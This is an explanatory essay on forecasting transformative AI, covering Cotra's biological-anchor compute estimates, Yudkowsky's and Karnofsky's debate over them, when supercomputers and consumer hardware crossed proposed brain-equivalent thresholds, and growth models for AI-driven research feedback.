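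Yudkowsky has argued that this omission, odd as it looks now, was hard to see at the time. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, AI researchers mostly wrote their programs by hand. They would code a chess program's search, adjust the value of a knight or a bishop over some trial games, and run it. Nobody could get neural networks with more than about three layers to learn well. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a human-level program to do a lot of learning, but he thought it would learn while it worked. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, later took over the field. Only then did researchers begin to use millions or billions of times more computation to train a program than to run it once.

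### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the fullest attempt to fill the gap. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train one transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it. Since nobody had trained such a model, she started from six biological quantities, or "anchors", and gave each a probability of being the best guide.

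| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median total (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
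| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the calculation above. Cotra used a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and also got 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times the computation DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She then multiplied by a thousand, because machines seemed to learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some knowledge that a machine has to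 acquire, such as what a face looks like.

Even with the extra factor of a thousand, she thought the anchor was probably too low. If it were right, training a transformative model would perhaps have cost between $30 million and $1 billion, which several companies could have afforded. She therefore ruled out totals below AlphaStar's and gave less weight to totals up to 10^27, which raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28. The fact that no company had trained such a model is reasonable evidence against the lowest totals, but only if companies in 2020 had a fair idea of what larger models could do.

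For the neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight between them, she used a product of three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

"Seconds" here are subjective, each being the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Cotra assumed that the model would need 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs would probably be somewhat less efficient. A network of the usual kind that runs at this rate would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated that it would have to see roughly 2 × 10^13 examples, based on how existing networks need more data as they grow. At 32 subjective seconds per example, training would take about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, close to her median of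 10^31.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of an example, which she called the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience a model has to go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A program that handles customer-service calls gets feedback within minutes at most, and it can learn much of what it needs, such as grammar, from one word at a time. But a transformative model might also need the human ability to pick up a complicated new skill over months, which evolution could test only over a whole generation. Cotra found anything from one second to several years plausible. Going from short to long horizons alone raises her median estimate of the total by seven orders of magnitude.

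The genome anchor keeps the long examples but needs far fewer of them. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and the human genome holds only 750 million bytes. If researchers could do the same, they would have to adjust 7.5 × 10^8 numbers instead of 3 × 10^14. Cotra checked this against the mouse, whose genome is about the same size as a person's. If genome size determines how much computation training needs, then training a model with about a tenth of a mouse's brainpower to learn new video games quickly would take 10^11 FLOP a second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 examples, or 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That would have cost little more than $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models without success, so she thought this anchor was probably too low as well.

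Finally, the evolution anchor estimates the computation needed for the brute-force approach that Yudkowsky had illustrated with a Moon-sized computer. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed an average population of 10^21 animals over that time, each with about the nervous system of a nematode worm, which she estimated at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP every second, and 10^41 over the whole period. By her figures, all the nematodes alive now perform slightly more computation than all the people.

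She thought 10^41 was probably more than researchers would need. Animal populations are as large as their surroundings can support, which may be far larger than an efficient search requires, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. By this measure, AlphaStar's whole training run used only as much computation as evolution did in a small fraction of a second, yet produced something much more capable than the first animals with neurons.

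### How the totals became dates

A training run becomes affordable when the computation it needs, which falls as methods improve, meets the computation that someone is willing to buy. Cotra assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost a billion dollars and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which makes 4 × 10^26 FLOP. She then expected three trends to continue, which Epoch AI summarizes as follows:

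- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

Before the limits apply, the three trends together give a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 75 million times the 2025 run. At that rate, closing the gap takes 20 years, so a run of that size would become affordable around 2045.

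Combining all the anchors in this way gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Her more aggressive inputs moved the median to 2040 and her more conservative ones to 2090. She was estimating when training would become affordable by one particular route, but she thought the dates were also a rough guide to when transformative AI would arrive.

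Cotra (2022) revised her forecast two years later in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, putting the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, and she now thought it more likely that models could learn what they needed from short examples. She still saw reasons to expect later dates, including regulation, the size of the investments required and the difficulty of turning new abilities into economic change.

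### Yudkowsky's attack

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was wrong. His critique is a dialogue that begins in 1988, when an imagined Moravec says that the brain performs 10^13 ops, that supercomputers will reach this speed around 2010, and that strong AI should therefore arrive around then. This Moravec adds that even a thousandfold error would move the date by only ten years.

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the estimate for the brain hardly matters, because the date depends on three things and Moravec graphs only one of them. That one is computing power, which rises steadily enough to plot. The second is knowledge of how to build a mind, which also rises, but nobody knows how to measure it. The third is how much computing power a mind requires at any given level of knowledge, which is also unknown. The brain provides one data point for the third, but evolution found its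 design by methods that human engineers won't use.

Yudkowsky compared computing power to energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison of computing power only because they know less about it. Calculating a different biological quantity, such as the computation used in a lifetime or by evolution, would then repeat Moravec's mistake. He was also suspicious of Cotra's estimate of 2050 because it was thirty years from 2020. Vinge had quoted a half-joking law from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

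The comparison with watts is a good argument against using the brain's computing power to predict a date. But computation is related to a program's ability in a way that power consumption is not. Neural networks improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Cotra could use that pattern, which Moravec did not have in 1988, to estimate how much computation a larger network would need.

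Yudkowsky's criticism of her estimate of algorithmic progress was more specific. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, then someone using only the methods of 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation, which he found absurd. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a gap between Transformers and older networks that supports his criticism.

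Yudkowsky also offered people who insisted on biological anchors a better way to use them. Someone who knows nothing about minds might have to repeat evolution, which he remembered as taking about 10^43 FLOP, while someone who knows enough could build a mind directly with about as much computation as it takes to run one brain. The requirement falls from the first figure toward the second as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky reckoned that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces errors, had already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude. He did not think anyone could tell from this when the next large reduction would come.

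### A bound or a date?

Cotra had anticipated part of this criticism. She wrote that her estimate could still be useful even if transformative AI came by a completely different route, because by the time developers can afford the expensive route, someone may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, developed this into a general defense in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the objections he had heard but still found the method useful, since an anchor can limit how late a forecast should be without fixing the date. If a very wasteful way of building transformative AI would work with 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a better one should work with less.

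Yudkowsky replied that this holds only if the wasteful method works at all. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's exact design would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large it was. In that case, the total computation needed to train a brain-sized network of that kind wouldn't set any limit. Karnofsky did not expect the exact design to work either, but he thought something close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

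Karnofsky also disagreed about Moravec. He expected transformative AI around 2060 and noted that Yudkowsky seemed to expect it between 2025 and 2040. By either estimate, he thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive, because most people at the time gave the subject no thought. This argument supports Moravec's conclusion better than his method, since a forecast can come within a few decades of the truth by luck. Moravec's reasoning still left out the computation needed for training.

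Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of the dialogue suggests. Karnofsky accepted that the anchors gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to move to a later date. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was probably too late.

Events have since partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that the gains since 2020 have come largely from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, without the radical change of method that Yudkowsky expected. But progress has also been much faster than she forecast, as he thought it would be.

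The retrospective traces most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her forecasts of prices and spending were close. She based the algorithmic estimate mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation required halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can't directly optimize for a transformative task that no model can yet perform, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her estimate implies that software efficiency grows about 30% a year. In a 2025 review that used Epoch AI's data, John Crox found that it had grown about threefold a year. Together with the growth in hardware, this made the computation available for training, measured by what it can achieve, grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

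The choice of anchor mattered much less. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Changing the growth rate has a large effect. At 10.7-fold a year, the 75-million-fold gap in the example above closes in under eight years instead of 20. Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

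### The anchors and the models of 2026

AI companies often keep their training totals secret, but the trend allows a rough estimate for the largest runs. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. In Crox's comparison, computation per run grows 3.6-fold a year, not counting gains from software. Six years at that rate multiply GPT-3's total by about 2,200, which gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026.

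Cotra's totals are based on the methods of 2020, so the comparison must also account for better software. If software efficiency triples every year, then after six years each FLOP achieves as much as about 730 did in 2020, and a training run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Total with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Total ÷ 2026 run | The same, allowing for better software |
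|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, without Cotra's adjustments | 10^24 | 1/700 | 1/500,000 |
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 14 | 1/50 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 14,000 | 20 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 4 million | 6,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 40 million | 60,000 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 140 billion | 200 million |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 140 trillion | 200 billion |

The last column is much less certain than the one before it, since estimates of software progress differ so widely.

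Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime total some years ago. Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, more than twice what a brain computes in thirty years by Carlsmith's figure. PaLM could not do most of what an adult can. So either Cotra was right that the methods of the time needed far more computation than a person does to learn the same things, or the brain computes more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

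Current models can do much more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the best models of early 2026 could do tasks that take people hours and could almost do tasks that take a day. By the end of the year, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

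The retrospective treats this as evidence that the short-horizon anchor is too low, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model has to learn from. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token, which is about as short as an example can be, although later stages also reward it for completing whole tasks. If models trained largely this way can do a day's work, that is some evidence for Cotra's revised view that short examples may teach much of what longer tasks require.

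None of this shows which anchor is right, because no model has yet met Cotra's standard for transformative AI. She associated it with the world economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%.

If the computation available kept growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon total in a little over a year, the medium-horizon total in less than five years, the long-horizon total in about eight and the evolution total in about eleven. But this growth depends partly on spending. Computation per run grows 3.6-fold a year while the computation a dollar buys grows only 1.49-fold, so the cost of the largest run has to rise about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from a billion dollars, roughly what Cotra's prices imply, that cost would reach about $80 billion after five years, more than $1 trillion after eight and $16 trillion after eleven. Developers might be able to pay for the medium-horizon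 total, but they could probably reach the two highest totals only if software improved even faster than it has since 2020.

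## When were the thresholds crossed, and what followed?

Supercomputers passed every proposed figure from 10^13 to 10^17 ops between 2002 and 2018, about when forecasters had expected or somewhat earlier. Human-level AI did not follow at once. The fastest machines were used for other work, and AI researchers lacked the methods and the much larger amount of computation that training takes. Capable general-purpose AI arrived in the 2020s, the decade Moravec had named, but its makers used millions of times more hardware than the $1,000 computer he had in mind.

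### What the forecasters expected

When Moravec first wrote up his estimate of 10^12 ops, in 1974, the price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold each decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, and Intel had begun to make a whole computer on a chip. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million such chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

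By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo program for AI and expected a supercomputer of this power in about twenty years, if people worked on it as hard as the nuclear weapons laboratories worked on theirs. The hardware part of that forecast was almost exactly right. Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, owned ASCI Red, which became the first computer to sustain 10^12 FLOP/s around the end of 1996.

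In the 1980s Moravec began to make forecasts for cheap machines. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 ops by 2020 or 2030, and he later expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 in the 2020s or by about 2030. In 2009 he became more cautious, according to Grace (2015), who worked on the forecasting project AI Impacts. Home computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and he thought they would need another 20 or 30 years.

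Bostrom forecast the speed of supercomputers, starting from the fastest machine of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and assuming that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines as powerful as the record holders.

| Figure (ops) | Who proposed it | Forecast | First supercomputer to pass it | When about $1,000 bought it |
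|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988; low end of Merkle's range | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 (Moravec) | Earth Simulator, Japan, 2002 | 2017, with 32-bit numbers |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's lower figure | Supercomputer in 2004–2008 (Bostrom); $1,000 computer in the 2020s or by about 2030 (Moravec) | Blue Gene/L, US, 2005 | 2018, with 16-bit numbers |
| 10^15 | Yudkowsky, 2000, for a singularity; Carlsmith, 2020 | No date | Roadrunner, US, 2008 | Almost reached in 2025, with 4-bit numbers |
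| 10^16 | Merkle, 1989; Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 computer around 2023 (Kurzweil) | K computer, Japan, 2011 | Not yet |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper figure; Yudkowsky, 1999 | Supercomputer in 2015–2024 (Bostrom) | Summit, US, 2018 | Not yet |

The supercomputer dates come from the TOP500, a twice-yearly list that ranks machines by the speed they sustain on Linpack, a test that solves a large system of equations. Using theoretical peak speed instead would make some dates earlier. In his first postscript, from 1998, Bostrom noted that the US government had ordered a 10^13-ops machine from IBM for $85 million. That machine, ASCI White, had a peak speed above 10^13 in 2000 but sustained less than that. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak speed above 10^17 in 2016, two years before Summit sustained that speed.

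Both of Bostrom's forecasts were right. From his starting point to Summit, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, halfway between his two assumptions. Growth has since slowed to one doubling about every two years. The record holder in November 2026 was LineShine, a Chinese machine that sustains 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026). That is 18 times Summit's original speed eight years earlier.

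Bostrom's second postscript, from 2000, reported that IBM expected its Blue Gene computer to exceed 10^15 ops around 2005. Even this manufacturer's plan was too optimistic. The Blue Gene/L of 2005 reached about a quarter of that speed, and no supercomputer sustained 10^15 ops until 2008.

### Which operations count?

The dates for $1,000 of hardware depend heavily on the kind of operation. TOP500 speeds are for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 decimal digits. AI programs can manage with much less precision, and a chip can usually do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card with a list price of $999 when it went on sale in January 2025, has these peak speeds:

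- 9 × 10^11 operations per second with 64-bit numbers
- 5.6 × 10^13 with 32-bit numbers
- 4.5 × 10^14 with 8-bit numbers
- 9 × 10^14 with 4-bit numbers

So $1,000 buys either less than a tenth of Moravec's 1988 figure or almost a hundred times it. This thousandfold spread is as wide as Bostrom's range of estimates for the brain's computing power.

Low precision is probably the fairer standard for a brain. Bostrom assumed that a signal between neurons carries about 5 bits, and robot cameras usually record brightness in 8 bits. At 8-bit precision, the RTX 5080 reaches more than four times Moravec's 10^14. At 32-bit precision, reaching 10^14 cost about $2,000 in 2025.

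Moravec counted instructions, which causes a different problem. One instruction may add a single pair of numbers or, on some recent processors, sixteen pairs at once. Grace converted his figure with a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found among real computers, with both speeds in millions per second:

MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

For 100 million MIPS, this gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a third of the figure from treating each instruction as one FLOP. Strictly counting instructions gives the latest date for crossing the threshold. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing five instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, would execute 4 × 10^11 instructions a second, only 1/250 of Moravec's target. His caution in 2009 was therefore justified for ordinary processors, but graphics chips improved much faster at the repetitive arithmetic that AI uses.

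A count of operations doesn't measure how well a machine moves data. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, achieved about 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a test that requires much more movement of data, it reached 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. Its speed is 22 times Bostrom's upper figure on Linpack but less than a quarter of that figure on HPCG. A program that imitates the brain's dense connections might run closer to the HPCG speed.

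### Why did nothing happen in 2005?

Moravec's estimate was the first threshold to be crossed. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had exceeded it by reaching 2.6 × 10^14 ops, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he still knew of none. He also explained that his paper had set out only the case for superhuman AI by 2033, which he gave less than a 50% chance.

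If Moravec's estimate was right, this delay refutes the simplest hardware argument, in which human-level AI appears as soon as some computer matches a brain. Grace made the general point in 2015 that if people knew they had passed brain-level hardware uneventfully, they could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. But they didn't know, because estimates of the brain's computing power varied so much. She calculated that at 2015 prices, an hour of brain-level computing cost $3 by Moravec's estimate, $1,000 by Kurzweil's and $1 trillion by the highest brain-emulation estimate she considered.

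The delay has at least four possible causes, and there is some evidence for each.

The simplest explanation is lack of access. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 ops but that none was available for robotics work. The vehicles his company was building then carried computers with about 10^9 ops, which he compared to a guppy's brain. Blue Gene/L and Roadrunner both belonged to nuclear weapons laboratories. The use of machines at the top of the TOP500 for nuclear weapons work has not changed much. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that El Capitan, which LineShine displaced, also helps maintain the American nuclear stockpile.

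AI researchers got comparable machines about a decade later, as Bostrom had expected. In 2016 Nvidia began selling the DGX-1, a $129,000 computer for AI research, and OpenAI received one of the first. The DGX-1's peak speed was 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

The price of that machine also shows how much cost had mattered. The table below gives the price of 10^14 ops at various times, scaled up or down from the prices of real machines. The early prices are for whole supercomputers and the last two are for graphics cards alone, so the table somewhat overstates the fall in price.

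| Machine | Price and speed | Cost of 10^14 ops |
|---|---|---|
| US government order, 1997 | $94 million for 3 × 10^12 | $3.1 billion |
| ASCI White, ordered in 1998 | $85 million for 10^13 | $850 million |
| Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, 2004 | $6 million for 10^13 | $60 million |
| RTX 5080, 2025, 32-bit numbers | $999 for 5.6 × 10^13 | $1,800 |
| RTX 5080, 2025, 8-bit numbers | $999 for 4.5 × 10^14 | $220 |

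Even so, cost can't explain the whole delay, because human-level AI would have been worth far more than $1,000. Grace questioned Moravec's choice of that price, since a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, and many people earn hundreds of times more. She estimated that a machine able to replace a worker paid around $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million, and that using this price would make Moravec's date a little over a decade earlier. If the hardware alone had been enough, someone would have had a strong reason to buy it well before 2020.

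AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used a similar standard. It estimated when $2.6 million, the cost of employing someone at $100 an hour around the clock for three years, would buy 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a range based on how fast the brain moves information. It gave a 30% chance that this had already happened and a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040. At the RTX 5080's list price, $2.6 million buys cards with a combined 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 32 bits or 1.2 × 10^18 at 8 bits, so hardware has probably passed this threshold too.

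There is good evidence that methods were missing as well. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for five or six days on two graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At its record speed, Blue Gene/L could have done the same work in under two hours in 2005. A machine much smaller than a supercomputer could have done it in about six months, using 10^11 operations per second, which $60,000 would have bought in 2004 at the price of Virginia Tech's cluster.

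So researchers could have had this breakthrough years earlier if they had known how to build AlexNet and had the million or so labeled photographs it learned from. But a researcher who has to wait six months for each result can't find good methods by trial and error, so slow hardware probably delayed the methods too, as Moravec had argued from his own experience.

Bostrom's view of learning methods shows how hard it was to recognize the right one. He wrote that backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network to reduce its errors, worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together, might scale better. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections. Bostrom was right about the hardware dates but wrong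 about which learning method would benefit, and he could not have discovered his mistake from the small networks of the 1990s.

Finally, even the right method would have needed more computation than anyone had in 2005. At its record speed, Blue Gene/L would have taken 37 years to perform the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that trained GPT-3. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken Blue Gene/L 60,000 years.

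Better methods would have cut these times. If training efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, someone with the methods of 2026 could in principle match GPT-3 on Blue Gene/L in less than three weeks. But nobody could have had those methods in 2005, because developers found them by experimenting on much larger machines, and some of them use training text generated by other models.

### How much AI computing does the world have?

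The largest collections of AI hardware are now data centers that AI companies fill with specialized chips, not traditional supercomputers. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI, and it came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work, according to The Express Tribune. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

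Epoch AI measures this capacity in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It compares chips by the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15. The Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the highest power capacity of any in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, which together can perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second, or 14 million times Moravec's figure for a brain. At that peak speed, they could do all of Grok 4's training computation in about four days.

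By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were already running, according to Epoch AI's article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Together, the chips bought could perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity had recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of chips would reach about 10^23 operations per second by the end of 2026.

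Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together is 10^26, a thousand times as much. If the combined computing power of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that figure in about seven years, in early 2034. The gap is much wider than he expected, since by his formula a single year's spending on computing would buy 10^26 in about 2026.

The world's AI chips match more brains if each brain needs less computing. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16, they have the computing power of ten million brains. By Moravec's 10^14, which Kurzweil has since adopted, they have that of a billion, a tenth of the ten billion people that Kurzweil assumed. These totals use the chips' advertised speeds and leave out phones, personal computers and the products of smaller chip makers. They also ignore memory and communication between chips. Li estimated that capacity for running AI agents, which depends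 on both, grew 4.6-fold in the same year, so counting raw operations understates how quickly the chips' useful capacity is rising.

### Which forecasts came close?

At the end of 2026, AI systems can converse fluently, solve difficult scientific and mathematical problems, and often do a day's worth of skilled software work. Stewart reports that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. AI is still weaker at physical work, and no system can yet do everything people can.

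This is close to what Moravec expected of the 2020s, but the abilities came in a different order. He was forecasting robots and thought seeing and moving would take most of their computing power. AI has instead advanced fastest in work done in text and code.

Moravec's hardware forecast was also good. Graphics cards at about $1,000 reached 10^14 operations per second in 2018 by a generous count, and will probably do so before 2030 by a stricter one. But reaching that threshold wasn't why capable AI arrived when it did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 2025. That is 34 million times Moravec's figure.

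Two of Moravec's errors seem to have offset each other. He left out the computation needed for training, which made his date too early, and he set the budget at $1,000, which made it too late. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Spending on this scale can make sense because a company can train a model once and then run many copies of it, and OpenAI has around a billion users. Moravec was right that growing computing power would set much of the pace of AI, but he compared the price of one machine with the price of one worker.

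Kurzweil's hardware date was the least accurate. Two years after his date of 2023, the RTX 5080 fell short of 10^16 by a factor of 22, even with 8-bit numbers. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, $1,000 would not buy that much until late 2032. His formula failed because it assumed that the growth of computing would keep accelerating, but it slowed. Still, his long-standing prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible judging by the systems of 2026 than by his hardware forecast. Better software and far larger budgets made up for the slower fall in prices.

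Yudkowsky's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a singularity has not had a fair test, because when Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008, nobody had a self-improving program to run on it. Of the early writers, Vinge probably described the delay most accurately. He dated the singularity to between 2005 and 2030 and expected the software to lag well behind the hardware.

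## Does progress run away once machines do the research?

Progress runs away only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and the available data aren't sufficient to tell whether it does. AI is already speeding up AI research, roughly doubling the pace at one leading company, but that could happen even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The amount of hardware affects when a runaway would start and how fast it would go, but in most current models it doesn't determine whether one happens.

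### Two years, one year, six months

In the essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky started from the trend that computer speeds double about every two years. He then supposed that computers as capable as people take over the work. They need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so another two years' worth of thought takes them only one year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

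2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit within the four years after machines first matched people. Computing power would become infinite at the end of that period, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

By this arithmetic, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes. That is possible only if doubling the speed of computers consists entirely of thinking. Factories also have to make the new chips, and they don't run faster just because the designers think faster. Suppose the first doubling takes two years of thought and three months of manufacturing. The thinking time shrinks to almost nothing over later doublings, but each one still takes at least three months. Computers would then get at most sixteen times faster each year, which is very fast, but it is exponential growth and never reaches infinity.

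In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) quoted Yudkowsky's passage and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He took it to mean that the speed of hardware progress is proportional to the thought that goes into it, but he couldn't tell whose thought Yudkowsky was counting. If it was everyone's, the model conflicted with history, because the human population had grown greatly over long periods when computing hardware didn't improve at all. If it was only hardware researchers', doubling times should have shortened in proportion to their numbers. Hanson believed this had not happened in the previous half-century, though he had no figures. He also doubted that large numbers of computer researchers would have achieved much in 1700.

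Another list member, Damien Sullivan, objected that computers were already helping to design computers. Engineers used programs to lay out and simulate chips before building them, so each generation of chips helped to produce the next. He expected this to continue but saw no reason why it would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". His point weakens Yudkowsky's starting assumption that unaided human minds had produced the two-year doubling time. If some feedback was already at work, the doubling time included its effect.

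Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that machines would have exactly human abilities. He still considered the scenario a minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened, so the human record is no longer a guide.

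Hanson replied that the scenario might be very optimistic in other ways, so Yudkowsky had to defend it before anyone could accept it as a lower limit. Hanson was right, because leaving out some things that would speed progress doesn't make a forecast cautious if it also leaves out things that would slow it. Yudkowsky declined to supply equations, saying that he could draw a graph from past computing trends and the runs of Lenat's program Eurisko, but that it would be "a statistical lie".

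### Kurzweil's growth equations

Equations are useful here because "positive feedback" can describe both steady exponential growth and a runaway. Kurzweil wrote some down in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He let V be the computing speed that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W
dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. More knowledge leads to faster computers, which produce knowledge faster. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its own size and has a constant doubling time, so the growth is only exponential, as Sullivan expected.

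To get acceleration, Kurzweil added a term, N, for the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumed that N also grows exponentially. The rate of discovery becomes c₂NV, and knowledge grows double-exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. But the acceleration comes from the assumed growth in spending, and the machines' contribution is the same as before.

He also considered equations of the form dW/dt = W^a. If a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date. Yudkowsky's model corresponds to a = 2, because speed is both what the machines improve and the rate at which they work. If the machines used each small improvement at once instead of waiting for the next doubling, their speed would become infinite after 2.9 years instead of four.

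With a = 1.1 and the same growth rate at the start, it would take 29 years. Computing power would grow about 70-fold in the first ten years, compared with 32-fold under a constant two-year doubling time. An observer with noisy data might not notice the difference for several years.

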